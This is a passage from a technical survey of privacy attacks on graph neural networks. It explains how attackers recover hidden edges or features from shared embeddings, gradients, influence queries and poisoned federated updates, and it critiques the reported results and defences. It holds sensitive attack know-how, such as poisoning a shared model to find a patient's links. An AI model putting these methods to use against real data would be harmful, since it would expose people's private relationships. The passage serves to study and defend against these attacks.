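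For this model, Wu and colleagues prove that errors remain however large the graph becomes. They assume enough features and set $W$ to the identity matrix. With probability at least $1-1/n^2$, any fixed threshold between 0 and 1 leads to at least one of three outcomes:

- a false positive rate of at least $\frac{1-p}{2K}$ together with a share of missed edges of at least $\frac q2$;
- a false positive rate of at least $\frac{1-p}{2K}+\frac{1-q}{2}$;
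- a share of missed edges of at least $\frac{p}{2K}+\frac q2$.

The experiments use $K=3$, $p=0.3$ and $q=0.05$. With these values, the bounds are a false positive rate of 11.7% with 2.5% of edges missed, a false positive rate of 59%, or 7.5% of edges missed. An attack that missed only 7.5% of edges would still be very good, so the theorem rules out little beyond perfect recovery. The experiments are more discouraging for the attacker because they show a clear barrier across a wide range of depths and dimensions that persists in larger graphs.

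In this setting, the attacker can learn who belongs to which group. With these probabilities, 30% of the pairs within a group are real edges, and someone who knew the groups perfectly but nothing about individual edges would have an AUC of about 0.74. Group membership can be sensitive too. If the group consists of patients at a particular clinic, hiding which of them know each other does little to protect their privacy.

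### Results on real networks

Real networks have hubs, communities and features sometimes related to the edges, so none of these models describes them exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the attack on eight public datasets, with embeddings of 128 numbers. The table gives the AUC for Kipf and Welling's network, averaged over five runs. The "features alone" column gives the AUC from ranking pairs by the cosine of their raw features, which the attacker in this study doesn't have.

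| Dataset | Features alone | Untrained, 2 layers | Trained, 2 layers | Trained, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.774 |
| Chameleon | 0.552 | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.806 |
| Actor | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Citeseer | 0.874 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| PubMed | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.926 |
| Amazon-Products | 0.520 | 0.996 | 0.945 | 0.984 |
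| Reddit | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.950 |

The results for Amazon-Products best support the theory. Its features are almost useless for guessing edges, but an attacker using the embeddings gets an AUC of at least 0.945. The embeddings for Squirrel, Chameleon and Actor also leak a good deal about edges, although the features of these datasets are close to useless too. But an attacker who already had the features would gain nothing from the trained embeddings on Reddit and very little from those of the two-layer model on PubMed.

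Training lowered the score of the two-layer network on all eight datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that training makes the weights stretch some directions much more than others, which would raise the condition number in their theorem. If so, the most revealing batches may be the first ones in training, which a server that saves everything will have.

Adding layers does not reliably protect edges. Going from two layers to five lowered the trained score on six datasets, mostly by very little, and raised it on PubMed and Amazon-Products. High scores also don't give the attacker a clean list of edges. By the calculation in the previous section, at Cora's AUC of 0.978, about 80,000 non-edges would still rank above an average true edge.

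### Learning a decoder from other graphs

An attacker with an auxiliary graph can train a decoder to predict edges instead of using cosine similarity, which applies the same rule to every network. The attacker runs the auxiliary graph through the target model to get embeddings, and trains the decoder on pairs of nodes known to be connected or unconnected. The decoder then uses the received embeddings to score how likely each pair of nodes is to have an edge. It might learn that some coordinates are better evidence of an edge than others, or that two similar nodes are often connected to the same hub rather than to each other.

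Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar took this kind of approach in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020), one of the first studies of the problem. According to *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (Keji and Dibbo, 2026), their attack trained an encoder and a decoder on graph data from the same distribution as the target. The 2020 paper also introduced the cosine attack.

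A decoder normally has to learn from embeddings that the target model itself produced, because the embeddings of two separately trained models can easily differ by a rotation. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, but it would make a decoder that reads individual coordinates fail. In *Finding MNEMON*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) reported recovering edges with reasonable accuracy from only the matrix of node embeddings, without interacting with the model that computed them. The server in the vertical arrangement is in the same position as their attacker.

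Keji and Dibbo return to learned reconstruction with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The attack targets collections of small graphs, such as molecules, rather than one large network. The attacker can query the target model and has graphs from the same distribution as the model's training data. In the experiments, these graphs made up half of each dataset.

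The attack has two versions. In one, the generator receives a graph's embedding and label. In the other, it receives a graph and the label that the target model predicts for it. The second version is less relevant to intercepted messages, because someone who has only the embedding has no graph to use as input.

The attack's results are mixed when compared with those of a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. On NCI1, a dataset of molecules, the version of the attack that starts from graphs had a distance between generated and real graphs of 0.078 on one measure, compared with 0.150 for the autoencoder, at the middle of three noise settings. The version that starts from embeddings had a distance of 0.179 on the same measure, compared with 0.246, but was slightly worse than the autoencoder on two other distance measures. On AIDS and PROTEINS, the autoencoder did better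 on the first measure at the same noise setting, but the spreads are often as large as the averages, so neither method has a clear lead on those datasets. When Keji and Dibbo ran the attack with half of the data, it often did about as well.

The four measures compare whole graphs and don't count how many edges of a particular graph the attack got right, so a generator that ignored the embedding and produced typical molecules could score well on them. Training the same generator without the embedding would show how much the embedding reveals, but the paper doesn't include that test. The claim that better generators make these attacks more dangerous may be true, but this study is weak evidence for it.

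### Fitting a graph to the embeddings

An attacker who knows the model's weights and the node features can recover edges more directly by guessing a graph, running the model on it and checking whether the embeddings match. For the three accounts from the first section, the features times weights are 3, −2 and 1, and the embeddings are 0.68, 0.97 and 0. Cosine similarity is useless here because each embedding is a single number. But three accounts can form only eight different graphs, so the attacker can try them all, and only the true graph gives the right embeddings. For example, if accounts 1 and 2 had the only edge, the embeddings would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and if all three were linked, each would be 0.67.

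Nobody can try every graph on a real network, so the attacker has to search. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, do this by giving each pair of nodes a probability of being linked and improving the probabilities step by step. In each of 1,500 rounds, the attack

1. samples an approximate graph from the current probabilities;
2. runs the target model on it;
3. measures how closely the resulting embeddings match the received ones, layer by layer, along with any predictions or labels the attacker has;
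4. adjusts the probabilities to improve the match, with a penalty for values that stay near one half.

The attack also adds randomness to the features and the candidate graph. Otherwise, the features alone might reproduce the embeddings fairly well, and the search could settle on a wrong graph.

This approach matters most where linked nodes tend to have different labels, a pattern called heterophily. On a university website, for example, a course page may link to the lecturer's page more often than to other courses. Looking for similar embeddings can then lead the attacker to infer the wrong edges. *Beyond Homophily* includes a version of the attack that favors edges between nodes with different predicted classes, for use when the attacker can see the predictions.

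The next table compares the attack with a simple baseline that averages the similarity of two nodes' features and that of their embeddings. In both cases the attacker has the features and the embeddings from all layers. GPR-GNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, which helps it handle heterophily. The last three datasets are university websites.

| Dataset | Edges within a class | Averaging, Kipf–Welling | Fitting, Kipf–Welling | Averaging, GPR-GNN | Fitting, GPR-GNN |
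|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 0.781 | 0.864 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.943 |
| AIDS | 51% | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.827 |
| Wisconsin | 19% | 0.654 | 0.835 | 0.482 | 0.701 |
| Texas | 13% | 0.574 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.844 |
| Cornell | 9% | 0.381 | 0.697 | 0.562 | 0.843 |

The improvement is modest on the citation networks and large on the websites. On AIDS, Texas and Cornell, the attack does better against GPR-GNN than against Kipf and Welling's network, so a model that handles heterophily well may also expose more of the graph.

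Some of the gains are less impressive than they seem. For Kipf and Welling's network, the largest relative gain is on Cornell, when the attacker also has predictions and labels. Averaging gets an AUC of 0.328 and fitting gets 0.674, which Zhou and colleagues report as a 105.5% improvement. But an AUC of 0.328 means that true edges usually rank below non-edges, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would get 0.672, almost the same as fitting. The attacker would need to know that links on the site mostly join different kinds of page, but the heterophily version of the attack also assumes this. When the attacker has only features and embeddings, as in the table, reversing the Cornell baseline for the same network gives 0.619, and the fitted graph does better than that.

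The same arithmetic applies to the paper's proposed defence. On Texas, the defence lowers the score for similarity between embeddings from 0.353 to 0.156, which the paper counts as less leakage. But an attacker who knows about the heterophily could reverse the predictions, and would then score 0.647 without the defence and 0.844 with it.

The simpler attack scored higher on Cora. For a two-layer Kipf–Welling network, Zhou and colleagues report a best score of 0.905, while Wu and colleagues reached 0.978 with plain cosine similarity, without knowing the weights or the features. The two studies trained their models differently, and the embeddings had 16 numbers in the first and 128 in the second. Width may well explain much of the gap, since it strongly affected the attack on random graphs. If so, an assessor would learn more from testing a system at its actual embedding width than from choosing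 the most sophisticated attack.

The fitting attack also needs more knowledge than most receivers have. The server in the vertical arrangement lacks the features and the weights of the graph layers, and a neighbouring client in horizontal learning has the weights but only its own nodes' features. The attack is best suited to cases where the features are public, or where the clients share them and try to hide only the edges. It also scales poorly because it keeps a probability for every pair of nodes. The largest network in the tests has 3,327 nodes, whereas a network of a million accounts would have about 500 billion pairs. The attacker would first have to narrow down the candidates, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example to each node's most similar nodes.

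The paper also proves a limit that no choice of model can get around. Let $I(A;H\mid X)$ be the mutual information between the edges and the embeddings when the features are known, which measures how much the embeddings reduce the uncertainty about the edges. If the embeddings keep everything that the edges contribute to predicting the labels $Y$, then

$$I(A;H\mid X)\ \ge\ I(A;Y\mid X).$$

The theorem implies that if the edges help predict the labels, embeddings that preserve this benefit must contain some information about the edges. The theorem allows this information to be about groups rather than individual edges, as in the dense block model, so a useful embedding doesn't have to reveal which nodes are linked.

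### Spectral embeddings

Some systems share a structural summary of the graph instead of embeddings from a neural network. A common choice is a spectral embedding, which comes from the normalised Laplacian matrix $\mathcal L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours. An eigenvector of $\mathcal L$ is a vector that $\mathcal L$ only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectral embedding takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each node's entries in them as its coordinates. It is computed from the edges alone, without node features or learned weights.

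Anyone who has all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues can multiply them together to recover the graph. The main protection is therefore that the client sends only some of them, but a small number may be enough to recover the edges. For the path of four people, the first two eigenvectors give the coordinates (0.41, 0.58), (0.58, 0.41), (0.58, −0.41) and (0.41, −0.58). The dot products of these coordinates are 0.47, 0.17 and 0.47 for the three linked pairs, and 0, 0 and −0.17 for the others. A threshold of 0.1 therefore recovers the whole graph from half of the eigenvectors. The first eigenvector alone can't separate edges from non-edges, because it depends only on how many neighbours each person has.

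*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, 2026) studies a harder version of this problem. The attacker passively collects spectral embeddings of many small fragments, each covering the nodes within one or two steps of a central node. Each fragment has at most 16, 32 or 64 eigenvectors, and some have added noise. The attacker also sees the first eigenvalue the client left out, but has no features, labels or model weights. Eigenvectors have no fixed sign, and those that share an eigenvalue can be rotated freely among themselves, so the coordinates of two fragments don't match even where the fragments overlap.

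The attack first estimates the edges within each fragment with a heat kernel, a weighted version of the products in the path example. Its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$e^{-t\lambda_1}\,u_1(i)\,u_1(j)+\dots+e^{-t\lambda_k}\,u_k(i)\,u_k(j),$$

where $u_r(i)$ is node $i$'s coordinate from the $r$-th eigenvector, $\lambda_r$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, and $t$ is a number that controls how quickly the weights fall. A large entry suggests an edge. The attack then uses the nodes that fragments have in common to rotate them into alignment. It tries many small random samples of these nodes and keeps the rotation on which most of them agree, so a few badly distorted nodes can't spoil the fit. Finally, it adjusts all the fragments together to reduce errors that built up along the way.

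The attack improves on earlier methods for joining fragments mainly by scoring how reliable each fragment is. The score depends partly on the spectral gap, the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one left out. If a disturbance changes a fragment's Laplacian by at most $e$ and the gap is $g$, the embedding changes by at most $\sqrt{2k}\,e/g$ after the best rotation. Fragments with a wide gap are therefore more reliable, and the attack requires more evidence to join those with a narrow gap. Where the evidence is too weak, it leaves the fragments separate.

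Nguyen-Cong and colleagues report that their attack had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on seven of nine datasets. When noise gave each embedding a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$, the attack kept 75% of its F1 score without noise. The guarantee covers each fragment separately, but an edge between two people appears in the fragments of many people around them, so the edge's overall protection is weaker than $\varepsilon=2$ suggests.

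The theory behind the attack is on firmer ground for single fragments than for whole graphs. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues prove that the heat kernel recovers a fragment's edges exactly if the entries for linked and unlinked pairs are far enough apart. They also propose that, given a sufficient spectral gap and enough eigenvectors, a different algorithm could recover a whole graph in reasonable time with a relative error of at most

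$$\frac{\|\hat A-A\|_F}{\|A\|_F}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat A$ is the reconstructed adjacency matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is a demanding standard. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the number of wrongly classified pairs can be at most 1% of the number of edges, so a long list of false alarms would fail it. But the argument for this proposal is heuristic, and Nguyen-Cong and colleagues list the missing steps as open problems.

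The paper gives formulas for a threshold on how many eigenvectors, $k$, are safe to share, but they can't justify a particular choice of $k$. They assume that the eigenvalues get smaller as $k$ increases, whereas the embedding uses them in order from smallest to largest. It would be safer to run the attack on the graph in question with different values of $k$ and see where it starts to succeed.

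## Recovering edges from returned gradients, labels and deliberate disturbances

In the vertical arrangement, the second company has no graph, but Zari and colleagues show that it can use the cut-layer gradients it receives to guess which users are linked. It compares the gradients by cosine similarity, as in the attack on embeddings, and needs no labels, auxiliary graph or change to the protocol.

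This works even though the gradients come from the server, which doesn't have the edges either. The main reason is that a user's gradient depends on the user's label, and linked users often have the same label.

### How a gradient gives away a label

The simplest case has two classes and a server with a single layer. The server combines the two companies' embeddings of user $i$ into a predicted probability $\hat y_i$ that the label $y_i$ is 1. With the usual log loss, the second company receives the gradient

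$$g_i=(\hat y_i-y_i)\,a,$$

where the vector $a$ contains the server's weights for that company's embeddings. All users in a batch share the same $a$, so only the number in front of it differs. Since $\hat y_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, this number is negative for every user with label 1 and positive for every user with label 0.

Suppose $a=(2,-1)$. A user with label 1 and a prediction of 0.7 gets the gradient (−0.6, 0.3), and one with label 1 and a prediction of 0.4 gets (−1.2, 0.6). These point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. A user with label 0 and a prediction of 0.4 gets (0.8, −0.4), which has a cosine of −1 with both of the others. The company can therefore split the users into two groups by label, even if it doesn't know which label each group has. In this simple case, the cosines contain no information about the edges beyond this grouping.

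Labels leak through gradients in vertical learning generally. *LEA* (2026) describes earlier attacks that infer binary labels from the length or direction of each gradient. *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (Arazzi, Conti and colleagues, 2023) studied label inference for graph models.

With more classes and a deeper server model, the gradients also depend on the predictions in more complicated ways. To check whether labels still explain the attack, Zari and colleagues compared it with one that predicts an edge between every pair of nodes with the same label. They used 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs from Photo, a network of Amazon products with eight classes. The gradient attack predicted 9,740 edges and the label attack predicted 9,811. The two attacks had 9,717 predicted edges and nearly all their mistakes in common.

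About 83% of the pairs that the gradient attack classified as edges were real edges, but half of the pairs in this test were edges. Only 0.41% of pairs in the whole Photo network are edges, so at the same error rates the precision would be about 2%.

### What labels alone reveal

The server already has the labels, so it can run the label attack directly. Zari and colleagues derive its accuracy, the share of all pairs that it classifies correctly. Let $n$ be the number of nodes, $\pi$ the density of the graph, $\rho$ the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, and $\alpha_c$ the share of nodes in class $c$. Then

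$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(1-\sum_c\alpha_c^2\Big)+(2\rho-1)\,\pi.$$

The first term is the share of pairs with different labels. The attack classifies all of these pairs as non-edges, which is nearly always correct because edges are rare. The second term adds the edges that the attack finds and subtracts those it misses.

In sparse graphs the second term is tiny, so the accuracy depends almost entirely on how evenly the nodes are spread over the classes. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of privacy. On Cora the formula gives about 82%, but an attacker who predicted no edges would score 99.86%. With two classes of equal size, the accuracy is about 50% even if every edge joins nodes with the same label, although the attacker could then rule out half of all pairs without missing an edge.

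Comparing the attack with random guessing is more informative. If $s$ is the share of pairs with the same label, the attack's precision is $\rho\pi/s$, which is $\rho/s$ times that of random guessing. The second column of the table gives $\rho/s$, calculated from each dataset's homophily and class balance. The other columns give the accuracies, in percent, that Zari and colleagues report for Kipf and Welling's network.

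| Dataset | Label attack compared with guessing | Gradients | Own embeddings | Own features | Labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 5.2 times | 82.1 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 83.8 | 81.8 |
| Cora | 4.5 times | 81.7 | 65.8 | 71.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 |
| Computer | 3.7 times | 78.2 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| Citeseer | 4.1 times | 82.8 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| Twitch, Germany | 1.2 times | 58.8 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
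| Twitch, English | 1.2 times | 53.3 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 53.5 |
| Twitch, France | 1.0 times | 50.9 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The second company can use its gradients, embeddings and features. Of these three, gradients gave the highest accuracy on five of the seven datasets, by more than ten points on Photo, Cora and Computer. On Citeseer, features did practically as well. The Twitch networks connect users of a streaming site, and their labels record whether a streamer uses explicit language. This has little to do with who is connected to whom, so labels were almost useless there. On the French network, features worked best.

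For each attack that needs a threshold, Zari and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which a real attacker couldn't do without knowing the edges. The embeddings in the table are the second company's, computed from its own features without the graph, so the results don't show that gradients reveal more than the graph embeddings that the server receives. Even on Cora, where labels help a lot, the label attack's precision is only about 0.65%, so it would mainly be useful for narrowing down the candidates for another attack.

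Someone who can only query the finished model may also be able to run the label attack, because a good model's predictions are close to the labels. Zari and colleagues prove this for two classes when the model gives every node's true class a probability of at least 63%. Choosing all pairs whose predictions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.866 then gives exactly the same list as choosing all pairs that share a label.

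The gradient attack works best early in training because the gradients shrink towards zero and become harder to tell apart as the predictions improve. The attack's success hardly depended on how many of the features the attacker had, and adding more parties or making the server's model deeper didn't stop it. With four residual blocks (groups of layers with shortcut connections), the accuracy on Cora was 81.3%, compared with 81.7% for the two-layer model. These results make sense if the attack relies on labels, because none of these changes affects the labels.

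### Why noise on the edges did little

An obvious way to protect edges is to add noise to them. Zari and colleagues tested LapGraph, a method from *LinkTeller* that satisfies edge-level differential privacy. The graph's owner adds random noise to every entry of the adjacency matrix and keeps only the largest entries as edges, about as many as the real graph has. Zari and colleagues compared LapGraph with a defence in which the server changes some of the labels before training. The next table shows the results on Cora at settings where the two defences reduce model accuracy by about the same amount.

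| | No defence | LapGraph, $\varepsilon=6$ | 30% label budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's test accuracy | 84.0% | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy of gradient attack | 81.7% | 82.2% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of attack on own embeddings | 65.8% | 76.9% | 57.2% |

LapGraph adds noise to the edges, which ruined the model but didn't weaken the gradient attack, because the attack infers edges from the labels and the noise doesn't change those. The noise even made the second company's embeddings more useful for guessing edges. Zari and colleagues suspect that the server relied more on that company's data once the graph became noisy, so the company's embeddings reflected the labels better.

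This doesn't contradict the differential privacy guarantee, which can't prevent someone from guessing that two people with the same label probably know each other. The second company could make the same guess if it got the labels elsewhere, even if the social network company had never taken part. If we judge an attack by what it reveals beyond what the attacker could already guess, the gradients mainly leak the server's labels, and the attacker then infers the edges from homophily. The server is therefore better placed to fix the problem than the owner of the graph.

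The label defence uses the accuracy formula above. The server may change a limited number of labels, and it chooses new class sizes that maximise $\sum_c\alpha_c^2$, making the classes as unequal as that limit allows. More pairs then have the same label, so a shared label is weaker evidence that two nodes are linked.

The defence works better than LapGraph against these attacks, but it still lowers the model's accuracy considerably. On Cora, a budget of 5% lowered the model's test accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, while the gradient attack's accuracy only fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. A budget of 90% lowered the label attack's accuracy from 82% to 0.14%, which is Cora's density and the score for naming every pair as an edge, as the attack does when all nodes have the same label. The attack was then no more precise than guessing, but the model's test accuracy was down to 29.8%. The drop in the attack's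 accuracy also exaggerates the gain in privacy, since its precision was below 1% to begin with.

Instead of changing the labels, a server could change the gradients it sends back. *LADSG* (2025), a defence for vertical learning in general, replaces gradients with similar ones and also anonymises the labels. *LEA* points out that an attacker who only gets gradients for a whole batch can't see each individual's gradient. Researchers would have to show that either approach also stops the pairwise comparison on graphs.

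### Changing one node and watching the others

An active attacker can look for edges more directly by changing one person's data and checking whose results change. *LinkTeller* considers two divisions of an internet company. One holds the edges and runs a trained graph neural network, and the other holds the node features. To get predictions, the second division sends the features of a set of users to the first, which returns a vector of class scores for each user.

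The attacker in the second division first submits the true features and saves the predictions $P$. It then multiplies the features of one user $v$ by $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small number, and submits everything again to get $P'$. The influence of $v$ on the others is

$$I_v=\lim_{\Delta\to 0}\frac{P'-P}{\Delta},$$

which has one row for each user. The length of row $u$ measures how strongly $v$ affects $u$. After repeating this for every user, the attacker sorts all pairs by influence and applies the density rule. For $n$ users this takes $n+1$ queries.

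In the three-account example from the first section, account 2 has edges to accounts 1 and 3, and the features times weights are 3, −2 and 1. If the attacker raises account 1's features by 1%, its contribution rises from 3 to 3.03. Account 2's output then rises by $0.408\cdot 0.03$, or about 0.0122, and dividing this by 0.01 gives an influence of 1.22. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

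| Account changed | Effect on account 1 | Effect on account 2 | Effect on account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.82 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

Accounts 1 and 3 don't affect each other, so they have no edge. Account 2 shows no effect on account 3 because account 3's value is negative before ReLU, so its output stays at zero after a small change. Account 3's effect on account 2 is 0.41, which still reveals the edge between them.

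*LinkTeller* proves that in a network with one layer of this kind, two nodes without an edge have no influence on each other. With $k$ layers, this holds only for nodes more than $k$ steps apart, so a non-zero influence no longer proves that there is an edge. If the example had a second layer with a weight of 1 and no ReLU, account 1's influence on account 3, to which it is not linked, would be 0.50, while account 3's influence on account 2, to which it is linked, would be 0.34. The unlinked pair would have the higher influence because account 1 has larger values. Linked pairs usually have more influence on each other than unlinked pairs, but not always.

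The attack did very well against two-layer networks. *LinkTeller* tested all pairs among 500 randomly chosen nodes, so its precision figures reflect how rare edges really are, unlike figures from balanced tests. The number of edges the attacker named was half the true number, equal to it, or twice it. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Network | Half as many | Right number | Twice as many |
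|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 87.9%, 48.1% | 71.8%, 78.5% | 43.5%, 95.0% |
| Twitch, France | 95.0%, 44.3% | 84.1%, 78.2% | 51.3%, 95.3% |
| Protein interactions | 99.5%, 51.5% | 89.5%, 91.9% | 49.0%, 100% |

Comparing the nodes' features or predictions, as earlier attacks did, found almost none of these edges. This attack worked well even on Twitch data, where those of Zari and colleagues were close to useless. Homophily doesn't matter much to an attacker who can see a change travel along an edge. The attack was less reliable on Flickr, a network of images. When it named a quarter as many edges as actually existed, its precision averaged 64% but varied widely between runs, and it was only 15% among nodes with many links.

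Noise on the edges makes more sense against this attack. If the first division perturbs the graph once and uses the noisy version for both training and predictions, the attacker can at best recover the noisy graph, however many queries it makes. *LinkTeller* derives a limit for any attack on a model with $\varepsilon$-edge-level privacy:

$$\text{precision}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\pi.$$

For a graph as sparse as Cora, this bound is 0.4% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 21% at $\varepsilon=5$. At $\varepsilon=7$ it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attack. In the experiments, models with $\varepsilon$ above 5 didn't always withstand the attack. The proof also assumes a random graph, in which labels and other edges give the attacker no extra clues.

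The graph's owner could also try to detect the attack. A user who submits the same nodes hundreds of times with one of them slightly altered is suspicious, and a limit on queries would slow the attack. *LinkTeller* acknowledges that such measures offer no guarantee.

The attack works only if the attacker's features are aggregated over someone else's edges. In the vertical arrangement of Zari and colleagues, the second company's data are added only after the aggregation, so changing one user's features would change only that user's prediction. An organisation that wants to protect its edges therefore has a reason to combine data after aggregation, although this may make the model less accurate.

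### Poisoning the training of a shared model

A client in horizontal learning can influence the shared model. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether one of its patients, $u$, has a relationship with a patient $v$ at another hospital. *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the hospital train the model to make a wrong prediction for $u$, then check whether the prediction for $v$ changes too.

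The attack begins when the model has nearly finished training:

1. The attacker records the model's predictions for a set of target nodes.
2. For several rounds, it sends the server updates that make the model worse on $u$.
3. It records the predictions for the target nodes again and measures how far each one has moved.
4. It names as neighbours of $u$ the nodes that moved more than a threshold.

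The attacker measures the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ before and after the poisoning, this is

$$\Delta(v)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

A node whose prediction changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) gets a score of 0.19, while one whose prediction changes only to (0.78, 0.22) gets 0.001. The attacker sets the threshold by trying the attack on its own nodes, whose edges it knows. With several thresholds, it can also estimate whether a target is one, two or three steps away.

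In one version of the attack, the attacker gives $u$ a false label. In the other, it moves the weights in the direction that raises the model's loss on $u$. In both, the attacker adds the poisoned update to a normal update for its other nodes, subtracts part of a pre-attack update, and scales the result to length 1 so that it attracts less attention. Yang and colleagues describe the label version as a black-box attack that needs control of only the local data. But these steps also require control of the update, and a client that only changed a label might have much less effect.

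The experiments used five clients, one of them malicious, and 40 rounds of poisoning. For the version that raises the loss, Yang and colleagues highlight 91% precision and 92% recall on Citeseer, but their results table gives 95% recall for that setting, and another passage gives 96% and 93%. On Cora, the same version reached 95% precision and 99% recall, compared with 77% and 85% for the *LinkTeller* attack.

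These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work across a whole network. On Cora, it separated direct neighbours from unconnected nodes with an AUC of 0.982. Among some 2,700 nodes, that would rank up to about 50 unconnected nodes above an average true neighbour, and a node in Cora has only about four neighbours. A precision of 95% is therefore hard to explain unless neighbours were much more common among the targets than in the full network. The AUC for telling direct neighbours from nodes two steps away was only 0.723, so the attack is much better at finding nodes near $u$ than at identifying which of them are directly linked to it.

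One reason may be that the poisoning changes only the model's weights and sends nothing along the edges. These changes affect a neighbour of $u$ because its embedding includes some of $u$'s features, but they could also affect an unlinked node with similar features. An attack based on similarity alone did far worse on Cora, with a precision of 38%, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. A more direct test would compare $u$'s neighbours with unlinked nodes that have equally similar features.

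Another problem is the choice of $u$. Yang and colleagues choose nodes with no edges in the attacker's own graph, and create a new node if there are none. A patient invented for the attack has no relationships at other hospitals to discover, though an existing patient may well have some.

Yang and colleagues also tested server-side defences. FoolsGold compares the clients' updates with each other, FLDetector looks for clients whose updates differ from its predictions, and FLTrust compares updates with a reference update that the server trusts. The table gives precision, then recall, on Cora with Kipf and Welling's network.

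| Defence | False label | Raised loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5%, 97.5% | 95.1%, 99.2% |
| FoolsGold | 84.9%, 88.4% | 86.4%, 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 74.6%, 77.1% | 76.2%, 78.8% |
| FLDetector | 74.1%, 77.2% | 70.0%, 72.9% |

All three defences help, but none stops the attack. However, the attack is easy to notice because it lowers training accuracy. When the attacker raised the loss with no defence, the model's training accuracy on Cora fell from about 95% to 71%, and it recovered to only around 84% after the poisoning ended. A server that monitors accuracy could halt training and investigate.

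The attack worked best when it started late in training, between rounds 250 and 300 of 500. Starting at round 150 gave noticeably lower precision, because later honest updates diluted the effect. Precision also rose with the overlap between the clients' nodes, from 90% to 98% on Cora as the overlap rate went from 0.2 to 0.4. Increasing the number of malicious clients from one to ten out of 15 raised precision only from about 91% to 96%.

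The attacker also has to get predictions for other clients' nodes, computed with their edges, and a system that gives clients only the model's weights doesn't provide these. The attack is slow as well. It takes 40 rounds for each person of interest, so examining 500 people one after another would take 20,000 rounds. It therefore suits someone investigating a particular patient better than someone mapping the whole network.

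### Altering one's own data to sharpen the attack

A malicious client can also try to make the shared model's predictions reveal more about everyone's edges. *Double Whammy* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes DMan4Rec, an attack in which the client changes the features of its own nodes before training, aiming to make the model's predictions more similar for linked nodes and less similar for unlinked ones.

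The client makes these changes in 100 small steps. Each step should reduce the squared distance between the predictions of linked nodes and the cosine between those of unlinked nodes, while a third term accounts for the classification loss. (A single step can't do both with the signs Chen and colleagues print, so at least one sign must be a misprint.) The client then takes part in training as usual, and afterwards queries the shared model and compares the predictions for each pair of nodes using eight measures of distance and four other combinations. A separate attack model, trained on the client's own edges, uses these numbers to predict which pairs are linked.

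Chen and colleagues report that their attack, DMan4Rec, improves AUC by up to 9.2% over the best existing attacks. This is a relative improvement over an attack that doesn't alter any data. For GraphSAGE on Cora, that attack has an AUC of 0.885 and DMan4Rec has 0.967. But an earlier method, in which the client alters its edges instead of its features, already reaches 0.958. Across four datasets and three kinds of network, DMan4Rec's lead over this method is always less than 0.015. Each experiment was run only three times, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

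The other reason DMan4Rec leaves the edges alone is that this may make the attack harder to detect. On the two Amazon datasets, the distribution of similarity between neighbouring nodes looks almost the same before and after the changes. The shared model also classifies nodes about as well as it does without the attack, so monitoring accuracy probably wouldn't reveal DMan4Rec, though it would reveal the attack by Yang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tried adding random noise to the model as a defence, but this reduced the attack's performance by at most 12% and also made the model less accurate.

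The high scores again depend on the mix of linked and unlinked pairs in the test. In the same experiments, an attack that did no better than guessing had a precision of 50%, which implies equal numbers of each. Over all pairs in the network, DMan4Rec's precision of 96.8% for GraphSAGE on Cora would fall to about 4%. That is still around 29 times better than guessing, but most of the links an attacker inferred without other evidence would be false.

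## Recovering node features from embeddings and neighbour sums

An attacker may care more about a customer's own record, such as deposits, income or a diagnosis, than about who the customer deals with. Neighbour sums are the simplest messages to test for feature recovery, because they give the receiving client linear equations in other people's features.

### Neighbour sums as a system of equations

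Suppose that a client's boundary nodes have edges to some outside nodes. Let the rows of $X$ be the features of the outside nodes. The matrix $B$ has a row for each of the client's boundary nodes and a column for each outside node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two and a 0 elsewhere. The client receives one sum per boundary node, and together the sums form the matrix

$$S=BX.$$

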